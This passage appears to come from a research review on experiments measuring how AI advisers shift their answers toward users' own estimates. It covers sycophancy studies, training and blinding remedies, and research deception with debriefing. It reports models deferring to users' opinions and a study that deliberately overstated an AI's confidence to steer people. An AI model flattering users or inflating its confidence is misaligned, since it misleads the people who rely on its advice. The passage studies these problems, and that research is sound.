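Because u is unrelated to anything the judge or adviser knows, regressing the advice on u gives a slope of λ. In the running example, an adviser with a λ of 0.6 answers 96 when told 80 and 102 when told 90. If u and the unexplained variation in the advice both have a standard deviation of 10, about 400 questions are enough to estimate λ with a standard error of 0.05.

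Researchers can also use the noise to estimate w. If the judge moves 30% of the way toward the advice, raising the advice from 96 to 102 raises their final estimate from 84.8 to 86.6. Dividing the 1.8-point change in the estimate by the 6-point change in the advice gives w = 0.3. This works only if λ is clearly above zero and the judge gives advice the same weight whether it is close to their initial estimate or far from it.

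Adding noise to the estimate can't show whether the adviser is right to move toward it, since a sensible adviser would also give the altered number some weight. Researchers should therefore also use BASIL's comparison, attributing the estimate to the user half the time and to a third party the other half. If the slope is 0.6 for the user and 0.4 for the third party, the difference of 0.2 is a rough measure of deference. Jhang ran a related comparison on models without users, describing the same numbers as either the output of a random-number generator or from a reliable source.

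The researchers could also vary how reliable they tell the adviser the person's estimate is, because an adviser that pools information should move further toward a more reliable estimate. When Bakshi and colleagues told seven models that people's answers about risk were very reliable, five responded to the answers about as strongly as they had without that information, possibly because they treat answers as reliable by default.

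Participants should see only the adviser's number, because a chatbot that mentions "your estimate of 90" to someone who said 80 would reveal that the estimate had been altered. Adding noise to the estimate also makes the advice worse, which is acceptable for trivia but not for medical questions.

### Hiding the estimate or asking for it later

Three groups are enough to separate the effect of revealing an estimate to the adviser from the effect of forming one before seeing advice. The first group states an estimate that the adviser sees, the second states an estimate that the adviser doesn't see, and the third gets advice before stating anything. The first effect is the difference between the first and second groups, and the second effect is the difference between the second and third.

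Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel covered part of this with human advice, in studies where people could not form their own estimate before seeing the advice. In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, participants gave all their initial estimates before learning that they would see other people's answers. This keeps the expectation of help from reducing the effort people put into their first estimates, and it would suit the first two groups here.

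People who see advice first have no initial estimate, so researchers can't calculate w or k for them individually, but researchers can give them different blind estimates at random and measure how far their average answers differ. In an open conversation, people in the second group may mention their estimate without being asked, so researchers need to check the transcripts or restrict what participants can type.

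### Repeated rounds and chains

An experiment can ask many questions with the same adviser, which shows how trust develops, or run several exchanges about one question, which shows where the person and the adviser settle. Experiments with many questions are common and practical. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants completed 160 rounds in which they judged from a photograph whether a person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and revised their judgment. Jaquiery and Yeung found in pilot tests that people's preferences between advisers were apparent within 30 trials.

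Feedback complicates these designs because it teaches people about the task as well as the adviser. A judge who learns to estimate better needs less help, so w may fall even if trust does not. A group that gets feedback but no advice shows how much of the change comes from learning the task.

Researchers could program the adviser to start each round of a several-round exchange about one question either from its blind estimate or from its last answer. In the running example, the judge's estimates under these two rules are about 6 points apart after three rounds, so a short exchange may be enough to tell the rules apart. Longer studies can follow people for weeks. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks.

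In a chain, one person's final answer becomes the next person's initial estimate. Suppose a chain starts at 80, the adviser's blind estimate is always 120 and the truth is 110. If the adviser doesn't move and w is 0.3, each person closes 30% of the remaining distance to 120, and the fifth person finishes at 113. If λ is 0.6 and w stays the same, each person closes only 12%, and the fifth finishes at 99. An adaptive adviser would preserve the first person's mistake for longer.

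The face experiment by Glickman and Sharot was a short chain, but its AI did not adapt to the person it was advising. Other recent chains involving people and AI had different aims:

- *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested whether strategies discovered by AI survive as successive generations of people learn from each other, with human-only chains for comparison.
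- *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) varied which steps of a piece of writing a person handled and which an AI handled.
- *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, of AI agents and of both in equal numbers.

Chains are expensive because people in the same chain influence each other. A hundred people in chains of five provide only 20 independent observations.

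### Choosing the comparison

Each design also needs a suitable comparison group. A group without advice shows how often people change their answers on their own. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, participants switched on 0.3% of trials when the AI agreed with them, while a separate group working without a partner switched on 4%. The comparison suggests that agreement prevented most of the changes people would otherwise have made, which the 0.3% figure alone would not show.

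People who receive no advice must also give an initial estimate and then answer again. If they answer only once, a difference between the groups could come from the advice or from reconsidering the question.

A fixed-advice group shows how useful the adviser is when it doesn't adapt. The usual method is to store answers the model gave without seeing any user's estimate, then show everyone the same ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* did this in a repeat of its first study, which had used live queries. The stored answers prevented delays and failed replies. But comparing stored text with a live chatbot mixes the effect of adaptation with the effect of conversation. A better comparison is an otherwise identical chatbot that never receives the user's estimate.

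### A full protocol for an estimation task

This protocol combines a programmed adviser, outcome feedback, and advice adapted to a stranger. Participants estimate what percentage of the pixels in a briefly shown image are orange. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* used a similar task because it allows enough comparable trials per person to estimate each person's weight of advice separately. Participants also can't look up the answer or ask another chatbot.

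The true percentages lie between 25 and 75. A pilot study sets the viewing time so that people's typical error is about 8 points, and the programmed adviser's blind estimates have the same typical error. Each trial has four steps:

1. The participant sees the image, estimates the percentage, and states the probability that this estimate is within 5 points of the truth.
2. The adviser's estimate appears, except in the no-advice groups.
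3. The participant gives a final estimate and a new probability.
4. In the feedback groups, the true percentage appears.

The study has six adviser conditions. One gives no advice, four set λ at −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and one uses a λ of 0.5 toward another person's estimate, taken from pilot participants who judged the same images. Half the people in each condition receive feedback, which makes twelve groups of 100, or 1,200 participants in total. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) also used 100 people per group to study calibration.

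Each participant completes 10 practice trials without advice, 80 main trials and 20 final trials. In the final trials, everyone receives advice with a λ of 0 and gets no feedback. Since all participants now have the same adviser, any difference in how much weight they give its advice comes from their earlier experience.

The computer randomly assigns each participant to one group for the whole study and shuffles the images. Switching λ from trial to trial would need fewer people, but experience with one adviser could affect responses to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise this problem for experiments that show an official an algorithm's score in only some cases. They argue that how often officials see scores, and how often those scores are wrong, can change how they respond to the next score.

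**Payment.** Participants receive £10 for about 40 minutes, which matches the £15 an hour that Jaquiery and Yeung paid. The computer also picks three trials for bonuses. The first pays £1 if the initial estimate is within 5 points of the truth, and the second pays £1 if the final estimate is. The third pays £1 with a probability of 1 minus the Brier score of one of the two stated probabilities. A participant could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd estimate with 0% confidence, but would lose more on the estimate bonus than they gained.

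The four primary outcomes are net influence, the change in squared error from initial to final estimate, the change in the calibration gap, and the weight of advice in the final block.

The researchers plan to estimate k for each group with the blind-estimate regression described earlier, allowing it to vary between people. The computer also generates blind estimates for the no-advice groups but doesn't show them, so the researchers can measure how much apparent influence comes from people correcting their own slips. If these slips are typically 3 points, the regression would give a k of about 0.07 without any advice. They will subtract the no-advice figure from the others, compare each group with the λ = 0 group, and adjust for testing four outcomes.

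If calibration gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points between people, an experiment with 200 people per adviser has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points between advisers. An effect of feedback on that difference would have to be about twice as large to be detected as reliably.

The next table shows what the one-round formula predicts, before any feedback effects, if every judge has a w of 0.3 and all errors are unrelated.

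| Adviser | Net influence, k | Typical final error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 |
| λ = −0.5 | 0.45 | 5.7 |
| λ = 0 | 0.30 | 6.1 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.03 | 7.8 |
| λ = 0.5, toward another person's estimate | 0.15, plus 0.15 for the other person's estimate | 5.9 |

If k falls as the table predicts, people give close and distant advice the same weight. If k falls faster, they ignore close advice, and if it falls more slowly, they partly make up for the AI's shift toward their estimate by trusting the adviser more. If advice adapted to a stranger works about as well as blind advice, while advice adapted to the judge works worse, then the harm comes from advice repeating the judge's error.

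If confidence rises at a λ of 0.9 while error barely falls, that would be direct evidence that an adaptive adviser makes people overconfident. If the calibration gap stays the same, people are either discounting the agreement or were underconfident to begin with, and the initial ratings would show which.

The final block tests trust. If people who had the λ = 0.9 adviser without feedback now give advice more weight than people who had the λ = 0 adviser, the adviser's agreement, rather than its accuracy, increased their trust. If this difference disappears among people who had feedback, learning the outcomes corrects the effect. The λ = −0.5 adviser might lead to the most accurate estimates during the main trials but receive the least weight at the end. In that case, exaggeration would improve estimates only while people still trusted the adviser.

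These outcomes don't show what people are thinking when they accept advice. In *The "Double Bias" in Human-AI Interaction*, Pavlyk describes a pilot study intended to record this, in which 20 to 24 people think aloud while solving logic problems with either an agreeable or a challenging chatbot.

### Tasks without a known answer

Researchers can measure λ, w and k without knowing the right answer, but they need it to measure error or calibration. For forecasts, they have to wait until the outcome is known. For personal choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who started with opposite leanings. This comparison shows whether advice drives choices apart, but not whether the choices are good.

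Bakshi and colleagues' study of financial advice suggests another standard, based on how reliable the person's own answer is. People's two answers about risk had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and income explained a share of 0.21 of the variation in answers. If the rest of the inconsistency is noise, the share of a changed answer that an adviser should treat as a real change in attitude is

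(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this standard allows. That comparison assumes that a model responds to an answer it is told is very reliable as it would to the person's true attitude. It also treats all change between 2007 and 2009 as noise, although the financial crisis probably made some people more cautious. If the answers are assumed to be more reliable, with a correlation of 0.8, the excess mostly disappears for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the other six models' advice moves 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as the standard allows.

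### Simulated users in place of people

Researchers can use a language model to play the user, which is inexpensive and avoids participant fatigue. This can help them measure λ, a property of the adviser, if the model's messages resemble those of real users. It is much less suitable for measuring w, trust or confidence, which depend on how people respond.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared users simulated by language models with 50 people who had read the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The most accurate simulated user's rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. One model always looked the answer up, and another relied on weakly worded answers 66 to 93% of the time, while people did so only 6 to 15% of the time. These were open models with at most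 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. In an experiment on adaptive advice, such a user might accept too much of what the adviser suggests, which would make the loop look stronger than it is with people.

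Random assignment doesn't ensure that the simulated users in these experiments are comparable across conditions. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start playing a serious athlete, so the two coaches talk to different kinds of people. Lin and colleagues suggest asking simulated users about traits that the conversation could not have changed. If the answers differ between conditions, the comparison is unreliable.

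Simulated users are most useful for finding faults in an experiment before people take part. The Decision Lab's *Measuring Sycophancy in LLM Advisors* uses them to compare advisers. This can show how sycophantic the advisers are, but not how people use their advice.

### When the model changes during the study

A company may update its chatbot during an experiment. If researchers collected blind answers in March and adapted answers in April, the effect of an update could look like adaptation. They should collect both at the same time and run all conditions in parallel, so that any update affects every group equally. Repeating the same test questions each day would reveal a change.

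It also helps to use a dated version of the model, as *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) did with an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The result may then apply only to that version, so Conlon and Schwardmann randomly assigned each conversation to one of two models.

Researchers should fix the model, the prompt and the rules for excluding data before they see any results, because they could otherwise choose among many versions of the same experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) produced 2,430 versions of a single anchoring test by varying the model, the prompt, the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers.

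### Deception and debriefing

Many experiments on advice mislead participants about its source. Liu and Sinchaisri presented preset numbers as advice from two AI systems and a human expert, and Glickman and Sharot told some participants that an AI was a person. Trouche and colleagues went further and swapped participants' own answers with the advice. Researchers studying an adaptive adviser may be tempted to tell participants, falsely, that its advice is independent.

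Researchers can usually just withhold the explanation until the end. In the pixel experiment, they could tell participants that a computer program will give them estimates and that they will learn afterwards how it works. Both statements are true in every group that gets advice. Telling participants about λ at the start would protect them better, but it would change the behaviour the study measures. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would learn the details afterwards. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), participants learned only after the experiment that the chatbot might have given them wrong information.

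Before the debriefing, researchers should ask participants what they thought the adviser was doing. Some will have noticed that it shifted toward their estimates, which is more likely at a λ of 0.9 than at 0. Excluding them would leave the high-λ group with unusually trusting people compared with the group at 0. The main analysis should therefore include everyone, and a secondary analysis should include only those who noticed nothing.

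The debriefing should tell participants how far the adviser moved toward their answers and let them withdraw their data. This is a formality when the task was only to make estimates about pixels. But if a chatbot has spent three weeks supporting someone's side of a family quarrel, a one-paragraph debriefing may not undo the effect. Such studies need a way to stop early if a participant is being harmed, and they should check participants' views again after the debriefing.

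## What reduces the harm from an adviser that adapts?

The surest way to reduce the harm is to hide the judge's estimate from the adviser until the adviser has answered. Training a model to resist its users can also work, but it often makes the model ignore good evidence too. An interface could show people what the adviser would have said without their input, though no published study appears to have tested this with people. Some advisers use the judge's estimate in ways that help, for instance to decide when to give advice.

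### Withholding the estimate

Withholding the judge's estimate from the adviser prevents the adviser from moving toward it. In the running example, this cuts the final error from 25.2 to 18. Warnings are less dependable. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even users who knew about sycophancy sometimes became certain of something false. Outcome feedback helps people recognise a bad adviser, but it often comes too late or not at all.

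Judges can still form an estimate before they ask for advice, as long as they don't share it with the adviser. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people predicted most accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's. But Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who could not form an estimate first were more accurate.

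Thinking about a question before asking for advice also makes it harder to keep one's own view out of the request, as Reif, Larrick and Soll found in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), which reports two preregistered studies with 2,109 people. Their explanation is that thinking brings that view to mind, so it slips in. The usual advice to think for yourself before asking can therefore backfire unless people are also told to leave their conclusion out.

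Users can share what they know with an adviser without sharing their own estimate. A homeowner who wants a valuation, for example, can describe the new roof and the damp cellar without naming a price. After the chatbot has answered, they can also reveal their price and ask again. If the second answer moves toward their price and the chatbot can give no new reason for the change, the first answer is the one to use.

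### Asking a question instead of making a statement

The wording of a request can reveal what the user thinks, even if the user doesn't give a number. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether they are an allergen, so that the chatbot can't predict the answer the user wants.

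In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a related idea. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that affirmed or denied the same claim, some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

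Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose with the certainty the user expressed. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models respond to statements less sycophantically. Their estimates imply the following changes in the odds that an answer would score above any given level:

| Treatment of the user's statement | Change in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
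|---|---|
| The model is told not to be sycophantic | −46% |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | −62% |
| A separate model rewrites it, and the answering model sees only the question | −81% |

In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the odds by only about a fifth. The most effective treatment was the only one that hid the original statement from the answering model, so it was the closest to a blind estimate.

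These scores include flattery and validation as well as agreement, and the questions had no clear right answers, so the study can't show whether rewriting makes advice more accurate. Dubois and colleagues also caution that they used single exchanges and artificial prompts. For numerical estimates, the rewriting would also have to remove the user's number. Changing "I think the Suez Canal opened in 1905" to "Did the Suez Canal open in 1905?" keeps the anchor, so the prompt would have to become "When did the Suez Canal open?"

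### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to disregard the user's opinion works poorly as a way to get the same result. In their most detailed test, two models made 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. The table shows, in log odds, how far the models' answers were from the ones they gave without that information.

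| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know them | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Consider only a redacted version added to the conversation | 3.8 | 7.3 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but each instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the information. The models could not work out what their answers would have been without it.

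A model can check how it would answer without seeing the user's opinion by asking a copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave models a tool that sends a redacted question to a fresh copy of the same model. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, the models mostly adopted it, and they showed "dramatically lower rates of sycophancy" in tests with users' opinions. In a minority of cases, a model overrode the blind answer in the user's favour, which at least made the deference visible. When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they did so in at most 35% of cases, so a developer would do better to make the blind query automatic.

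### Recalibrating and training the model

Atwell and colleagues, who designed the BASIL test, tried to make models' probabilities more consistent with Bayes' rule. Their first method needs no training. It corrects a model's initial probabilities with isotonic regression, a standard technique that uses actual outcomes to move each probability closer to the observed frequency while preserving their order. The correction changes the odds of the initial estimate by some factor, and the method then multiplies the odds of the model's later estimates by that same factor.

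If events that a model puts at 40% happen only 30% of the time, correcting for this multiplies the model's odds by 0.64. If the model had moved to 65% after seeing some evidence, and to 75% when the user's opinion was added, the corrected probabilities are 54% and 66%. Atwell and colleagues found that correcting only the initial probabilities made the models less consistent, while correcting the later ones too made them significantly more consistent.

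But this method can't remove sycophancy. It multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the user has given an opinion, so the difference in log odds between the model's estimates with and without that opinion stays the same. GPT-4o mini's total shift toward the user barely changed, from 0.398 before the correction to 0.402 after it.

The two training methods aim to reduce the shift itself. BayesSFT takes estimates made with no opinion in the prompt and keeps the 200 on each task that best fit Bayes' rule. It then trains the model to give those same estimates when the prompt includes an opinion from a stranger or the user. BayesDPO shows the model pairs of possible estimates and rewards it for preferring the more consistent one. Neither method needs correct answers or human ratings, so neither rewards the model for pleasing people. Atwell and colleagues tested them only on Llama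 3.2 1B, the most sycophantic model in their study. The table gives that model's shifts in log odds.

| Version | Toward a stranger's opinion | Further shift for the user's | Total shift | Total shift, averaging five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Both methods made the model significantly more consistent, and BayesDPO reduced the total shift by about a third or more on both measures. BayesSFT nearly eliminated the model's special treatment of the user, but largely because the model had begun to follow strangers too. With five answers per question, the model's total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before training. Since BayesSFT teaches the model to give the same estimate whoever has spoken, this result suggests that the training did not generalize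 well to new cases.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

An adviser that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy, but it would also be useless to a judge who had better information. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both sycophancy and failure to update in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note with relevant evidence. A good adviser keeps its answer in the first case and changes it in the second.

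The researchers trained each model either only to resist pressure or to resist pressure and accept evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Resistance training: giving in to pressure | Resistance training: accepting evidence | Joint training: giving in to pressure | Joint training: accepting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
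| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, resistance training reduced the model's acceptance of corrections far more than it improved its steadiness. It would have looked like a success on a test that measured only sycophancy. Joint training was clearly better for this model, though it left the model more likely to give in on mathematics. Among the other models, joint training failed to improve both abilities on one to three of the four tasks. Qwen3 8B gave in fairly rarely before training, and resistance training made it give in more often on all four tasks.

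Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same components inside the models were involved in both kinds of change, which may be why training on one affects the other. This overlap may be smaller in larger models. Before training, all four models accepted the same note less often when the user presented it as their own thought. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 61% to 54%. A model that gives too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion can therefore also give too little weight to the user's evidence.

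### Showing people the blind estimate

A chatbot could also keep adapting but show its blind estimate next to the adapted one: "Without your figure, I would have said 120. Giving your 80 a weight of 60% makes it 96." A judge who understood this could ignore the 96, weigh the 120 against their own 80, and finish at 92, as if the chatbot had never adapted.

People might not use the display so well. A judge who took 96 and 120 for two separate opinions, and moved 30% of the way to their average, would finish at 88.4. That recovers only half of what was lost to the adaptation. An experiment could test this by adding the display to one of two otherwise identical chatbots. Christian and Mazor came closest to this test, but they showed the blind answer to the model instead of to a person.

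Displaying a model's independent judgment could show users where its reply to them differs. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of online posts with their replies to the people who wrote them. Models that disagreed with an opinion when judging it independently often told the user that they partly agreed.

The stated weight would also have to be accurate. Models are bad at estimating their own blind answers, the ones they would give without seeing the user's estimate, so the interface should calculate the weight from a second query that leaves that estimate out instead of asking the model to guess. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to check such guesses. In one example, a model had to say whether a user was wrong not to tip when collecting food. It answered "no" in 14 of 15 attempts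 when the user gave no opinion, and "yes" in 4 of 5 when the user thought the answer was yes. If asked whether the user's opinion had changed its answer, the model should therefore say that it had. That yes-or-no answer would warn the user, but they would need a numerical weight to recover the blind estimate.

### Advisers that choose when to speak

Noti and Chen used each participant's first estimate to decide whether to give advice. The 1,096 participants each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of their release before trial. An algorithm made an estimate without seeing the participant's. A second program, trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by other people, compared the two and showed the algorithm's estimate only when it seemed likely to be more accurate than the participant's.

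The table compares this group with four others. The Brier scores follow from the scores Noti and Chen report, and lower is better.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average weight of advice | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.281 |
| Always | 0.32 | 0.230 |
| At random | 0.77 | 0.245 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.81 | 0.219 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.79 | 0.175 |

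The program gave advice on 37% of the predictions, and its choice of whether to give advice was correct 74% of the time. Its participants did significantly better than those who always saw the advice, although the algorithm alone scored about 0.20. The last row is an upper limit, because no real program could have the outcomes in advance.

When this adviser gives no advice, the judge's estimate stands, just as it would if the adviser had repeated it. But unlike an adviser that only repeats, the program has used outcomes to learn when people are likely to be right. When it does give advice, it gives the blind estimate. Noti and Chen kept the two programs separate partly so that the algorithm had no incentive to distort its estimates to influence people.

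People also gave much more weight to advice they saw less often. Among participants who saw it at random, those who happened to get less of it followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but they caution that other differences between the groups may have contributed to the large gap in the table. Constant advice also discouraged estimates of zero risk, which participants made in 10.5% of cases without advice and which were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never put the risk at zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too, while those with selective advice continued.

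Selective advice led to fewer false alarms but more missed violations. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants who received selective advice wrongly flagged 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% for participants who always saw the advice. They missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for those who always saw the advice.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, go further by fitting the adviser to one person. Their method estimates where that person tends to be wrong and how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts them, given their confidence and the adviser's. It also counts the time spent resolving disagreements, and withholds advice when the expected benefit doesn't justify that time. A less accurate model can therefore be the better adviser if it is accurate on the cases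 the person tends to get wrong. These advisers added more value than standard ones in tests on real data, but the researchers simulated the people's behaviour.

### Overstating confidence

An adviser that knows people will discount its advice could exaggerate to make up for it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* by exaggerating how confident the advice was. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as whether a painting was Renaissance or Baroque, by moving a pointer along a scale to show how sure they were. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. In the first round of data, people didn't move it about half the time.

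The researchers used these data to predict how people would respond to advice, and searched for the display that would make their final answers most accurate. The adviser's answer stayed the same, but its stated confidence changed:

stated log odds = α × real log odds + β

An honest adviser has α = 1 and β = 0. The best display for these participants made the adviser look more confident than it was.

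A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque, and an independent adviser is 80% sure that it is Renaissance. Suppose also that both are well calibrated and that the two periods were equally likely to begin with. The judge's odds on Baroque are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the advice should divide them by 4. That leaves odds of 0.58, or a 37% chance of Baroque, so the judge should switch to Renaissance.

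A judge who makes only half the proper adjustment in log odds divides their odds by 2 instead of 4. They end up 54% sure of Baroque and keep an answer that is probably wrong. If the adviser claims to be 94% sure (odds of 16 to 1, or α = 2), the same judge divides by 4, reaches the right confidence of 37%, and switches, because the adviser's exaggeration cancels out the judge's discounting.

Experiments with new participants supported the idea. In Britain, 100 people did either the painting task or a task about recognising American cities. Those who saw the exaggerated confidence gained 5.2 percentage points more accuracy from the advice (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). The improvement was statistically significant across the British and American experiments together. But the advice on these two tasks was right about 90% of the time, far more often than people were on their own,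 so they had a lot to gain from following it.

The same exaggeration harms anyone who takes the advice at face value. A judge who began 70% sure of Baroque would end up 87% sure of Renaissance, when only 63% is justified. A judge who began 90% sure of Baroque would switch to Renaissance, when they should stay with Baroque at 69% confidence. Showing everyone the same exaggerated display therefore helps people who discount advice but harms people who trust it.

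One objection is that the method is dishonest. A person who asks how sure the adviser is gets a false answer, and can't consent to this because knowing about it would spoil the effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users, and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use. A β above zero also hides useful information. At β = 1, the adviser's stated confidence never falls below 73%, so users can't tell when it is guessing.

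The benefit may not last either, since the study did not examine how people adjust to an adviser over time. If users noticed that the adviser was right only 80% of the time when it claimed 94% confidence, and halved the weight they gave to its confidence, it would have to claim 99.6% to have the same effect. Selective advice avoids this escalation. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the algorithm reported its real estimate whenever it gave advice, and people gave selective advice about two and a half times as much weight as constant advice.
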